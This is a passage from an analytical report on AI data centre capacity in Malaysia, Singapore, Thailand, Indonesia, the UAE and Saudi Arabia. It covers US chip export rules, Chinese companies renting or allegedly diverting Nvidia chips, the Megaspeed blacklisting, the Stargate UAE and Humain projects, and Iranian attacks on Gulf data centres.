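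But Malaysia has not given up its neutrality. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament the same day that he would reject any condition that stopped Chinese companies from investing in chip production in Malaysia, according to HeadTopics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers*.

Operators have a more immediate problem getting servers. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told Dell and Supermicro, which build its chips into servers, to stop shipping them to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* quotes a cloud executive who told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for a licence and that it was "sheer chaos". Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately comment. Indian Defense News describes the halt as temporary and cites an unnamed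 person who said there was a way to release the delayed orders, but no date for doing so.

YTL Power's shares fell about 10% that afternoon, while the Malaysian market rose. Firmus, as an Australian company, seems to need a licence for new chips, as YTL does. Having OpenAI or Meta as a customer would probably not exempt Firmus if it buys the servers itself.

Within days of the announcement, banks stopped work on a US$480 million loan to Aolani, a small Singaporean cloud company, for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use in a Malaysian data centre. Some of the bankers involved now think the loan will not go ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance*. A banker in Kuala Lumpur said his institution had put new data centre deals on hold and expected to wait three to six months for clarity. Only a month earlier, seven banks had agreed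 to lend DayOne another RM15 billion for data centres in Johor, according to Hsiao (2026) in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*.

The rule is less clearly to blame for companies' postponed stock market listings. DayOne has paused a US listing that might have raised US$5 billion, and AirTrunk has delayed a property trust's Singapore listing until 2027. The Straits Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans* attributes DayOne's decision mainly to investors' doubts about the sector's high valuations and treats the rule as an added risk. Firmus abandoned its Australian listing in October, before the rule existed.

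DayOne is also ending an 18 MW lease to a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, which the US government blacklisted on 24 November, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*.

### How much could Malaysia lose?

The most pessimistic forecast comes from a single unnamed source, the former project manager who described the speculative power contracts. He told The Straits Times that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen", because operators had reserved about half of the contracted electricity for Chinese clients. By his own account, some of those reservations were bets on future demand, so part of the capacity might never have been built anyway.

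The French investment bank Natixis is similarly concerned and has better evidence. Its main estimate is that 32% of operational capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through its owners or tenants, and more than 45% in Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the overall share would be 63%. Not all of this capacity runs AI chips, though. A source familiar with DayOne told The Straits Times that TikTok uses its DayOne space for ordinary processors, which the rule does not cover.

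Losing a tenant is dangerous for an owner with a lot of debt. Natixis cites a cost model in which an owner who bought a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips mostly with borrowed money has to rent it out about 80% of the time to cover monthly costs.

Johor officials and several analysts are less worried. Lee Ting Han, the state councillor for investment, expects some delays but no widespread cancellations. Macquarie, an Australian financial group, predicts a "slowdown, not a halt", according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. RHB, a Malaysian bank, expects chip orders for data centres under construction or close to awarding contracts to remain largely intact for the next six to twelve months.

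Kenanga expects American companies to soften the impact, since hyperscalers that face restrictions on building at home may look abroad and do not need a licence in Malaysia. This is plausible, but Kenanga and RHB are mainly assessing construction companies, whose clients are already mostly American. A builder working for Google can do well even if a colocation operator with an empty hall and a large loan fails.

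American companies would also have to expand a great deal to replace Chinese demand. They accounted for about 30%, or roughly 2.5 GW, of the 8.4 GW of power contracts that Malaysian data centres had signed by June 2026. The research house CGS International describes the other customers as "less clear". Projects for American hyperscalers therefore look fairly safe, while unbuilt capacity meant for Chinese tenants looks the least likely to be built.

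### Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

Singapore is adding capacity in small, selective steps. In August 2026 it provisionally awarded 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, STT GDC and Keppel. The combined 200 MW is less than half of what DayOne Nusajaya already runs. CGS International thinks these projects and a planned data centre park on Jurong Island could be delayed. Digital Realty says it has more applicants than space and may favour tenants that can import chips easily. The telecoms company Singtel has installed 4 MW of a planned 6 MW for an AI platform meant mostly for public agencies and researchers in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Data centre REITs, related stocks slide as US imposes new rule*. Singapore's government wants the US to give trusted Singaporean companies access to advanced chips, and has offered to help check how companies use them.

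Indonesia's main attraction for data centre developers is Batam, an island close to Singapore. DayOne markets Singapore, Johor and Batam as a single region, in which Singapore provides the connections, Johor cheap land and power, and Batam room to expand. Firmus also has projects in Indonesia. The country has no single approval office, so investors must deal with several agencies, and AMRO says delays in granting tax exemptions deter some of them. Indonesia also lacks a dedicated export control system and relies on scattered customs and trade laws, according to Lebanon24's *قيود أميركية جديدة على رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a summary of an article in The Diplomat. This could count against Indonesian buyers when BIS reviews licence applications.

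The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* counts over 60 working data centres in Thailand and roughly 30 more that developers are still building. In May 2026, Thailand's Board of Investment approved three data centre and hosting projects worth 913 billion baht, more than the 728 billion baht for all 36 data centre applications it received in 2025. DayOne has started building there. Thailand has not fully implemented its export control law. Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice minister for commerce, has promised to scrutinise importers of advanced chips and act against any that send them on to other countries. She also warned that new projects might not be finished if Washington refuses them chips, while existing AI facilities could be less affected.

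## How have Chinese companies obtained compute in Southeast Asia?

Chinese companies have reportedly gained access to advanced American chips through Southeast Asia in two ways, which news reports often confuse. One is renting chips that stay in a data centre in Malaysia or a neighbouring country. The industry generally treated this as lawful until the November 2026 rule restricted it. The other is diversion, in which someone ships the chips to China without the required US licence. The confusion is greatest over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company accused of both.

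### Why renting was treated as lawful

Before November 2026, US controls depended mainly on where a chip went and who received it. They did not regulate where customers used its computing power, as Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* explains. ByteDance could therefore rent chips in Johor that it could not install there itself without a licence. ByteDance was not on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, so having it as a customer was not automatically a warning sign.

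An Nvidia spokesman defended this reading, telling the Wall Street Journal that the rules allowed clouds outside controlled countries "by design", according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, but its position was supported by BIS's long-held view that cloud computing is an unregulated service.

The arrangement still had to be a genuine rental. Aolani, the small Singaporean cloud company that supplies ByteDance, says its customers do not own its chips or have any claim over them. BIS now argues that exporters always needed a licence to supply chips on behalf of a Chinese company. If BIS is right, a cloud company that bought chips for a single Chinese customer had a weaker legal case than one with hundreds of customers.

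### What ByteDance and Alibaba use

The most detailed figures are for Aolani, which has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a plan to add 500 Nvidia racks holding 36,000 B200 chips, for about $2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted them to do AI research outside China and serve its foreign users. It was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

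The planned Malaysian cluster would need about 75 MW of IT power, based on Nvidia's reference design of 1.2 MW for eight racks. Each B200 in these racks does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the cluster would provide around 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than a hundred times what a data centre can now supply to Chinese companies without a licence.

It is unclear how much of this cluster exists. Aolani said at the time that it operated only about $100 million worth of hardware. Tom's Hardware mentions initial payments but says it is unclear who was funding the expansion. Aolani's stalled US$480 million loan suggests it was still raising money for ByteDance's chips in November 2026.

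Chinese companies reportedly train models in the region as well as run them. W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) says that US restrictions have forced them to train there. ByteDance's stated research purpose is consistent with training, although research can also mean many small experiments.

ByteDance rents data centre space on a much larger scale. By September 2026 it had committed to lease 838 MW from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, according to 凤凰网's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. The figure probably includes buildings that DayOne has not finished. DayOne's contracts usually run for 10 to 15 years, and customers must pay whether or not they use the capacity. ByteDance has also been the main tenant of a Bridge Data Centres campus at Sedenak Tech Park since 2022. The campus has a planned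 capacity of 110 MW, according to Mingtiandi. Malay Mail's *Johor looks to lock in ByteDance’s long-term commitment after China talks* (2026) puts ByteDance's data centre investment in Malaysia at more than RM29.5 billion (about US$7 billion).

Renting space is legally different from renting chips. DayOne's customers bring their own servers, and ByteDance needed a licence to bring advanced Nvidia chips. If ByteDance followed the rules, its space holds ordinary processors, less powerful AI chips or another company's servers. The Information reports that ByteDance uses the DayOne capacity for video services and online shopping, which is consistent with this.

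The same restriction applies to Alibaba's own data centres. Its cloud business opened two in Johor in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). It has since announced a third there, bringing its Malaysian total to six. In May, The Next Web (2026) reported that TikTok had official approval for a data centre in Thailand.

### Does ByteDance lease 90 per cent of Johor?

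Several industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor. In the same article, a source familiar with DayOne said that TikTok accounted for less than 40% of DayOne's 2.3 GW of bookings and used the space for ordinary processors. Both figures could be correct, because the first is for a single state and DayOne has sites in several countries.

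The DayOne source's percentage looks about right, since 838 MW is 36% of 2.3 GW. DayOne's prospectus attributes a higher share, 69.2% of revenue in the first half of 2026, to its largest customer. The two figures are compatible because revenue comes from buildings already in use, while bookings include future buildings, where other customers have a larger share. Malaysia provided 87% of DayOne's revenue in that period, according to The Business Times. Even if ByteDance paid for everything DayOne earned elsewhere, at least 56 of the 69 percentage points came from Malaysia, so ByteDance is clearly DayOne's dominant tenant there.

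The 90% claim is harder to support if it refers to all data centre capacity. Johor had 1,110 MW of operational IT power in mid-2026, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, cited in Huxiu's *柔佛数据中心在运容量亚太第一，承接新加坡溢出需求* (2026). Ninety per cent of that is about 1,000 MW, but ByteDance's entire DayOne commitment and the whole planned Bridge campus total 948 MW, some of it in Thailand and Finland.

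The sources may have mixed up operational and planned capacity. ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*, citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, forecasts that ByteDance's planned capacity in Johor will reach 960 MW by 2027. That is 86% of the state's operational capacity in mid-2026, but the share would fall to 56% once developers finish the additional 602 MW that was then under construction.

The claim might instead refer only to AI computing, but that would conflict with the statement that TikTok uses ordinary processors. Epoch AI attributes 473 MW to AI chips at DayOne Nusajaya, which would be almost half of DayOne's 962 MW of operational capacity across all its markets. If revenue roughly follows capacity, ByteDance's 69% share of revenue would leave only about 300 MW for DayOne's other customers.

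Other customers may have moved into buildings after June, which could explain the gap. Otherwise, either ByteDance uses some AI chips at DayOne's sites, perhaps through another company, or Epoch AI has overestimated how much of the campus runs AI. The source also said that four of DayOne's five largest customers were non-Asian companies, including Oracle. Chinese companies could still be using the sites through Oracle, which rents out computing power and reportedly had ByteDance as a top customer in early 2025.

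Settling the question would require a list of Johor's operational IT power by tenant, divided between AI chips and ordinary processors. The list would also have to name the companies that rent from cloud tenants. Malaysia's trade ministry does not have this information. In November it said it had no details yet about operators' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

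Malaysia's planned disclosure law would require data centres to report their electricity use and how many GPUs under US export controls they import. The GPU counts could quickly test the claim about ordinary processors, but they would not identify the renters. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says that colocation operators may know little about the ultimate users and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. DayOne could resolve part of the dispute by publishing how much operational capacity ByteDance uses in Johor and for what kind of servers.

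### Chips shipped to China

In a typical diversion case, a company in a third country buys chips for use there and someone later sends them to China. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* reports charges in at least two recent cases. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting $510 million of servers with Nvidia chips to China. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over an alleged scheme to smuggle 74 servers containing Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

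If proven, the US charges would be strong evidence against the long-standing argument of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI servers are too large and heavy to smuggle in volume.

In late 2025 The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training models on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips that had come from data centres in Southeast Asia. This allegation comes from a single news report, which is not enough to prove American concerns justified, although The Decoder writes that it did.

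### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singaporean offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It soon became a very large buyer of Nvidia chips. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

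In October 2025 the New York Times reported allegations that Megaspeed had made chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Only re-exporting them would clearly have been illegal at the time. Megaspeed responded in December that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it and found no evidence of violations, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026). The ministry contradicted part of this in November 2026, when it said that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and that routine visits did not amount to clearance, according to The Business Times.

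Trade records show that Megaspeed's Malaysian business bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. More than $800 million of hardware arrived after October 2025, months after Nvidia's internal block, according to New York Times reporting published in Korea JoongAng Daily. Nvidia says the block is still in place but has not explained these shipments. The records are good evidence that chips reached Malaysia, but they don't show that any left the country.

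The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect her of spying for China, an accusation that the Chinese government calls groundless and no court has upheld. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

Later that day in Washington, when it was already 24 November in Southeast Asia, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* quotes an official as saying that all had some link to Megaspeed. They included Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were involved in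 diversion or would become involved. BIS does not have to prove that diversion happened to list a company on these grounds.

The listed companies need a licence to receive any items subject to US export controls, and BIS will refuse by default. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's access to chips because it lacks a special designation for products made abroad. Tom's Hardware disagrees in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, because another US rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. On that view, the listing matters because BIS will probably refuse licences that it might otherwise have granted. Malaysia has gone further and told its investment agency to warn data centres not to host or serve any of the seven listed companies.

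Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate and promised to cooperate with the US government, according to Mint's *Nvidia responds to report on CEO Jensen Huang-alleged Chinese spy interactions*. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing. The Financial Times found that Apex gave Speedmatrix a loan in 2024 secured against Speedmatrix's whole business, according to Mediafax's *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (2026). The loan suggests a close financial relationship but does not show where the chips went.

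The diversion allegation remains unproven. The US Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but had not charged Megaspeed when NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* covered the listing. Singapore is also still investigating. Malaysia's prime minister said on 13 November that there was no indication of exports from his country, although his officials were still checking.

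### The allegation about YTL's data centre

In November 2026, a separate New York Times report said that Alibaba had used Nvidia chips in Malaysia remotely. Five people told the newspaper that Speedmatrix ran the chips for Alibaba at YTL's data centre in Johor, according to *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. The chips reportedly stayed in Malaysia while Alibaba and its customers used them over undersea cables.

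Two of the newspaper's sources said that Alibaba would promise to become a customer, Megaspeed would use that promise to raise money for chips, and a company such as YTL would then house the chips. The intelligence firm Infrawatch also found computer systems with Alibaba's name on YTL's network. This supports the claim that Alibaba was involved at the site, but it doesn't show how many chips Alibaba used.

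YTL called reports linking it to the transfer of chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*. The company said it provides colocation to several global customers, complies with Malaysian and US law, and is not affected by the November 2026 rule. This denial only partly addresses the allegation, because a colocation company can truthfully say it transferred no chips to China even if its tenant rents computing power to Alibaba.

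The reported arrangement might have been lawful under the usual reading of the old rules. But if Alibaba financed the purchase and was the main customer, the arrangement closely resembles deals that BIS now says always needed a licence.

### How much compute each route provides

Dividing the value of a reported hardware purchase by a price per H100-equivalent gives a rough estimate of its computing power. Aolani's planned cluster would cost about $28,000 per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI's figures for DayOne Nusajaya imply about $31,000 with the buildings included. Estimates based on these prices are probably somewhat high for older purchases, because H100s cost more for the same performance.

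| Case | Basis for the estimate | H100-equivalents | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting: Aolani's existing servers | $100 million of hardware in March 2026 | About 3,000 | Company gave the value; press reported the lease |
| Renting: Aolani's new cluster | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | Reported plan, delivery unclear |
| Renting: Speedmatrix | $4.8 billion of purchases | 155,000–170,000 | Purchases in trade records; Alibaba's use alleged |
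| Renting: ByteDance at DayOne Nusajaya | Up to 69% of Epoch AI's estimate for the site | 0–400,000 | Inferred from DayOne's revenue |
| Diversion: Super Micro case | $510 million of servers | 16,000–18,000 | Charged |
| Diversion: Taiwanese case | 74 servers, assuming eight chips in each | About 1,500 | Charged |
| Diversion: DeepSeek | "Thousands" of Blackwell chips, taken as 2,000–10,000 | 5,000–25,000 | Alleged |

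The table's estimates of the compute Chinese companies rent range from about 3,000 to 660,000 H100-equivalents. The true figure is probably above 100,000 if Alibaba used most of Speedmatrix's chips, as the New York Times' sources suggest. It could exceed even the upper estimate, which leaves out Chinese customers of American clouds in the region.

The diversion cases add up to between about 22,500 and 44,500, though some may be counted twice. That sum is a poor guide to the total, since successful smuggling rarely leads to a court case. If Speedmatrix did send a large share of its chips to China, the estimate for diversion would rise sharply and the estimate for renting would fall.

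These amounts are small beside China's domestic data centre capacity, which *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts at more than 24 GW. ByteDance's 838 MW with DayOne is about 3.5% of that. But megawatts understate the value of renting AI chips abroad, because Chinese companies cannot lawfully import Blackwell chips into China. They can import older chips with a US licence. In January 2026 the Chinese government approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Decoder. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit performance as an H100, so if all those chips arrived, they could exceed the computing power of Aolani's planned cluster and all of Speedmatrix's purchases combined.

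## What is being built in the Gulf, and on what terms?

The largest data centre projects in the Gulf depend on American chips, American customers and money from the region's governments. Chinese tenants, who did much to fill Johor's data centres, appear to have little part in these projects. In the UAE, developers are finishing the first 200 MW of a campus planned for 5 GW, but nobody appears to have announced by early December 2026 that this first part was running. Saudi Arabia began building its main AI campus in September. Iran has attacked data centres in the region, and the UAE is reconsidering whether to put so much computing power in one place.

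### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE-US AI Campus began as an agreement between governments. Donald Trump and the UAE's president attended its unveiling in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president.

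Stargate UAE is the first 1 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus. Khazna, a G42 company, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The other partners are Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Its reported cost is $30 billion, or $30 million per megawatt. This is close to the cost of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, about $33 million per megawatt, so it probably includes the chips as well as the buildings.

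The partners intend the site to serve users well beyond the UAE. According to The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the country to go from exporting energy to exporting "intelligence", and says its connections could reach about four billion people. American companies may also take space in the rest of the campus. According to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025), G42 was in advanced talks in October 2025 with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm.

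OpenAI has since cut back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad. The Abu Dhabi partners have also stopped using the Stargate name for the first phase, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. OpenAI says it is still making good progress in the UAE.

### Is the first 200 MW running?

OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, in May 2025, that 200 MW would go live in 2026. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, which backs G42, said in December 2025 that this phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). More than 5,000 people were working on the site at the time. By September 2026, Khazna was aiming for the fourth quarter, about three months later than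 Al Mubarak's date but still within the year OpenAI had promised.

Accounts from October differ on the phase's progress. The Colombian newspaper El Colombiano described it as almost finished and quoted an executive at a state AI company as saying that work "never stopped" during the war. Peng Xiao said on 26 October that American partners were coming to the UAE for computing power "because we are able to deliver now", though he may have meant capacity that G42 already had elsewhere. A day later, Zanon (2026) called the phase's progress unclear in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

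The buildings are therefore probably complete or close to it, and some servers may already be running, but full operation is less likely. Epoch AI allows three months for a finished building at DayOne Nusajaya to reach full capacity. At that pace, a hall completed in October would not reach full capacity until January 2027. The 200 MW belongs in the under-construction column until Khazna or OpenAI confirms that customers are using the site.

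The announcements also do not specify whether the 200 MW is IT power or facility power. The partners' figure of 100,000 GB300 chips suggests IT power, because the chip racks would draw 194 MW before cooling.

### The bargain with Washington

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure.

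The UAE has also made a much broader promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, which is easy to mistake for money already invested. The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* reports that the Commerce Department valued the UAE's direct investment in the country at over $1 trillion, while Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* calls a sum of that size a pledge. Semafor's description better matches OpenAI's, which also treats the $1.4 trillion as a commitment.

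Gulf money gives the region some leverage over its American partners. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion in July 2026 for one of the largest funds ever for AI deals. State-backed Gulf investors are also among the main backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November on energy, investment and government services. At the time, regional funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20–30 billion. OpenAI could hardly leave the Abu Dhabi project without risking its relationship with these investors.

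The bargain also gives American companies much of the access to the chips. Most companies on the UAE's approved list are American, and the only Emirati ones are G42 and Core42, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. Khazna is not on it, so chips for its data centres presumably have to go to G42 or to an approved American company such as OpenAI or Oracle.

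Other Emirati companies can apply to join the list. BIS judges each application on US security and foreign policy interests, including the company's ability to comply with the rules and its record, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) points out that the approval for Emirati government agencies does not cover their contractors or grant recipients, so a private company cannot avoid this review by working for the government.

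Earlier US administrations refused the UAE this treatment because they feared that chips or knowledge of them would leak to China. The Commerce Department gave mainly political reasons for changing course: the UAE's help in the war against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investment there. It also cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. But the UAE is the only country in its new group, A:5, that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate what they restrict. The change is better evidence of a close alliance than of strong Emirati export controls.

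The November 2026 rule limits what G42 can rent to Chinese companies. It should hurt the UAE less than Malaysia, because Emirati operators that follow the 2025 agreement have few Chinese customers to lose.

### What one licence amounts to

Before the approved list existed, G42 needed a licence for specific quantities. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed it to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, reportedly received an approval of the same size. Microsoft had its own licences for the UAE.

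At 72 chips to a rack, 35,000 GB300s fill 486 racks, which draw 68 MW at 140 kW each. The usual figure of about 70 MW for such a licence therefore covers only the chip racks. Adding Epoch AI's allowance for switches, storage and management brings IT power to 78 MW. Facility power would be about 92 MW at a PUE of 1.18 and 109 MW at a PUE of 1.4.

The licence allowed chips equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, similar in size to ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. This was a large increase for the UAE, which according to Al Mubarak had only a "couple of thousand" chips at the time. But the first phase of Stargate UAE needs almost three times as many chips as the licence allowed.

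The approved list has since removed that obstacle in the UAE. If G42's approval lapsed in April 2027, its American partners could still fill the data halls with chips, but they would own chips that G42 might have preferred to own itself.

No other country in the Middle East has this status. Humain still needs licences, and a company building a large AI site in Qatar, Kuwait or Bahrain could not rely on the Emirati exemption either.

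### Humain and Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia set up Humain as its national AI company under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the country's sovereign wealth fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) says that the state oil company Aramco holds 49%. Most reports say only that PIF owns Humain, which is consistent with a 49% Aramco stake if PIF has kept the majority.

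Humain's largest identified site is at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea coast that forms part of the Neom development. It is working there with DataVolt, a Saudi developer that will own and operate the campus. Announcements for this one site use several capacity figures:

| Part of the Oxagon campus | Capacity | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 100 MW | Under construction |
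| Whole first phase, including that block | 360 MW | Partly under construction, the rest planned |
| Full campus | 1.5 GW | Mostly planned |

The full-campus figure comes from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). None of the site is operational. The first capacity is due in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW of the first block. It plans to install Nvidia chips there for customers around the world.

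Humain will have some computing power sooner. In October 2026 it announced a plan with Nvidia for up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips. The first 14 MW is for about 6,000 B300s in Humain's own cloud, and installation is due to start before the end of the year. If a B300 counts the same as the GPU in a GB300, these chips are equivalent to about 15,000 H100s. The other 70 MW is for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, from mid-2027.

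The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 MW are for one unnamed American customer. The first 6,000 chips fit easily within the 2025 approval. The Vera Rubin chips may not, because the approval is expressed in GB300 equivalents and newer chips would use it up faster. Humain will probably need another licence for them, since chips in Saudi Arabia require one even when the customer is American.

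Humain's targets are far larger than its known projects. It aims for 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Oxagon's first 100 MW and the Nvidia plan total at most 184 MW, and less if some of the Nvidia chips go to Oxagon. The 2027 target looks out of reach unless Humain has large sites well advanced elsewhere or counts capacity that will still be under construction.

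Humain wants customers to sign before it builds, so that it can borrow against their contracts and rely less on its shareholders. It is also seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a data centre fund. On 8 November it signed two loans worth up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. About $293 million is for chips with 25 MW of IT power. The remaining $373 million is for substations and transmission lines that could eventually supply 1 GW of IT power.

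Nexithon Technologies concludes that Saudi Arabia expects grid connections to be harder to get than chips. The loans suggest this, but they are little guide to how soon the 1 GW will be used. Even the chip loan looks small for its purpose. At the price per megawatt of ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster, 25 MW would cost about $830 million, nearly three times the loan, so Humain would also need other money.

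American cloud companies are building in Saudi Arabia too. Amazon has promised up to 50 MW for an "AI zone" by 2028, and Microsoft planned to open a cloud region in the east of the country in November 2026. A cloud region may be used mostly for ordinary computing, so its opening would not show how many AI chips Microsoft has there.

### The attacks on data centres

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In July satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain, after Iran said it had fired missiles at them. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months after the March attacks.

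Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE directly. In April its armed forces published a video with a purported map of the site, under the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked. At $30 million per megawatt, the first 200 MW would put about $6 billion of buildings and equipment in one place.

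In September six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its original plan for a single campus of about 26 square kilometres. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centres spread across the country. Officials were considering putting some of the centres underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains in the north and north-east. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and equipment to jam electronic signals.

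The first phase is expected to stay where it is, with some extra protection from air attack. The change mainly concerns the other 4 GW, and the UAE may not have decided on it. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and schedules. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details, without confirming or denying the report.

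Dispersal would limit how much a single strike could destroy, but it would make the site somewhat less useful for very large training runs. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, wants protection to extend to the substations, cable routes and undersea links that keep a data centre running, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). Dispersal would leave more to defend, because every additional site needs its own share of this infrastructure. A bunker also does little to keep a data centre running if it loses its power line.

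An adviser to data centre operators in the region told Bloomberg that the war had not deterred local investors, while some international ones preferred to wait. Khazna says it has seen no slowdown in demand. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, expects the large Western cloud companies to spread their data centres more widely as a hedge. He warns that without long-term commitments from these companies, the Gulf projects could become high-tech real estate without servers.

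That warning applies more to the later stages than to the first 200 MW, whose American partners have an approved route to chips. It also applies more to Saudi Arabia, where Humain has a preliminary agreement with its first international customer and the war is at least as close. Riyadh's airport came under attack in October, the month Humain announced its plan with Nvidia.

### Can the UAE supply the electricity?

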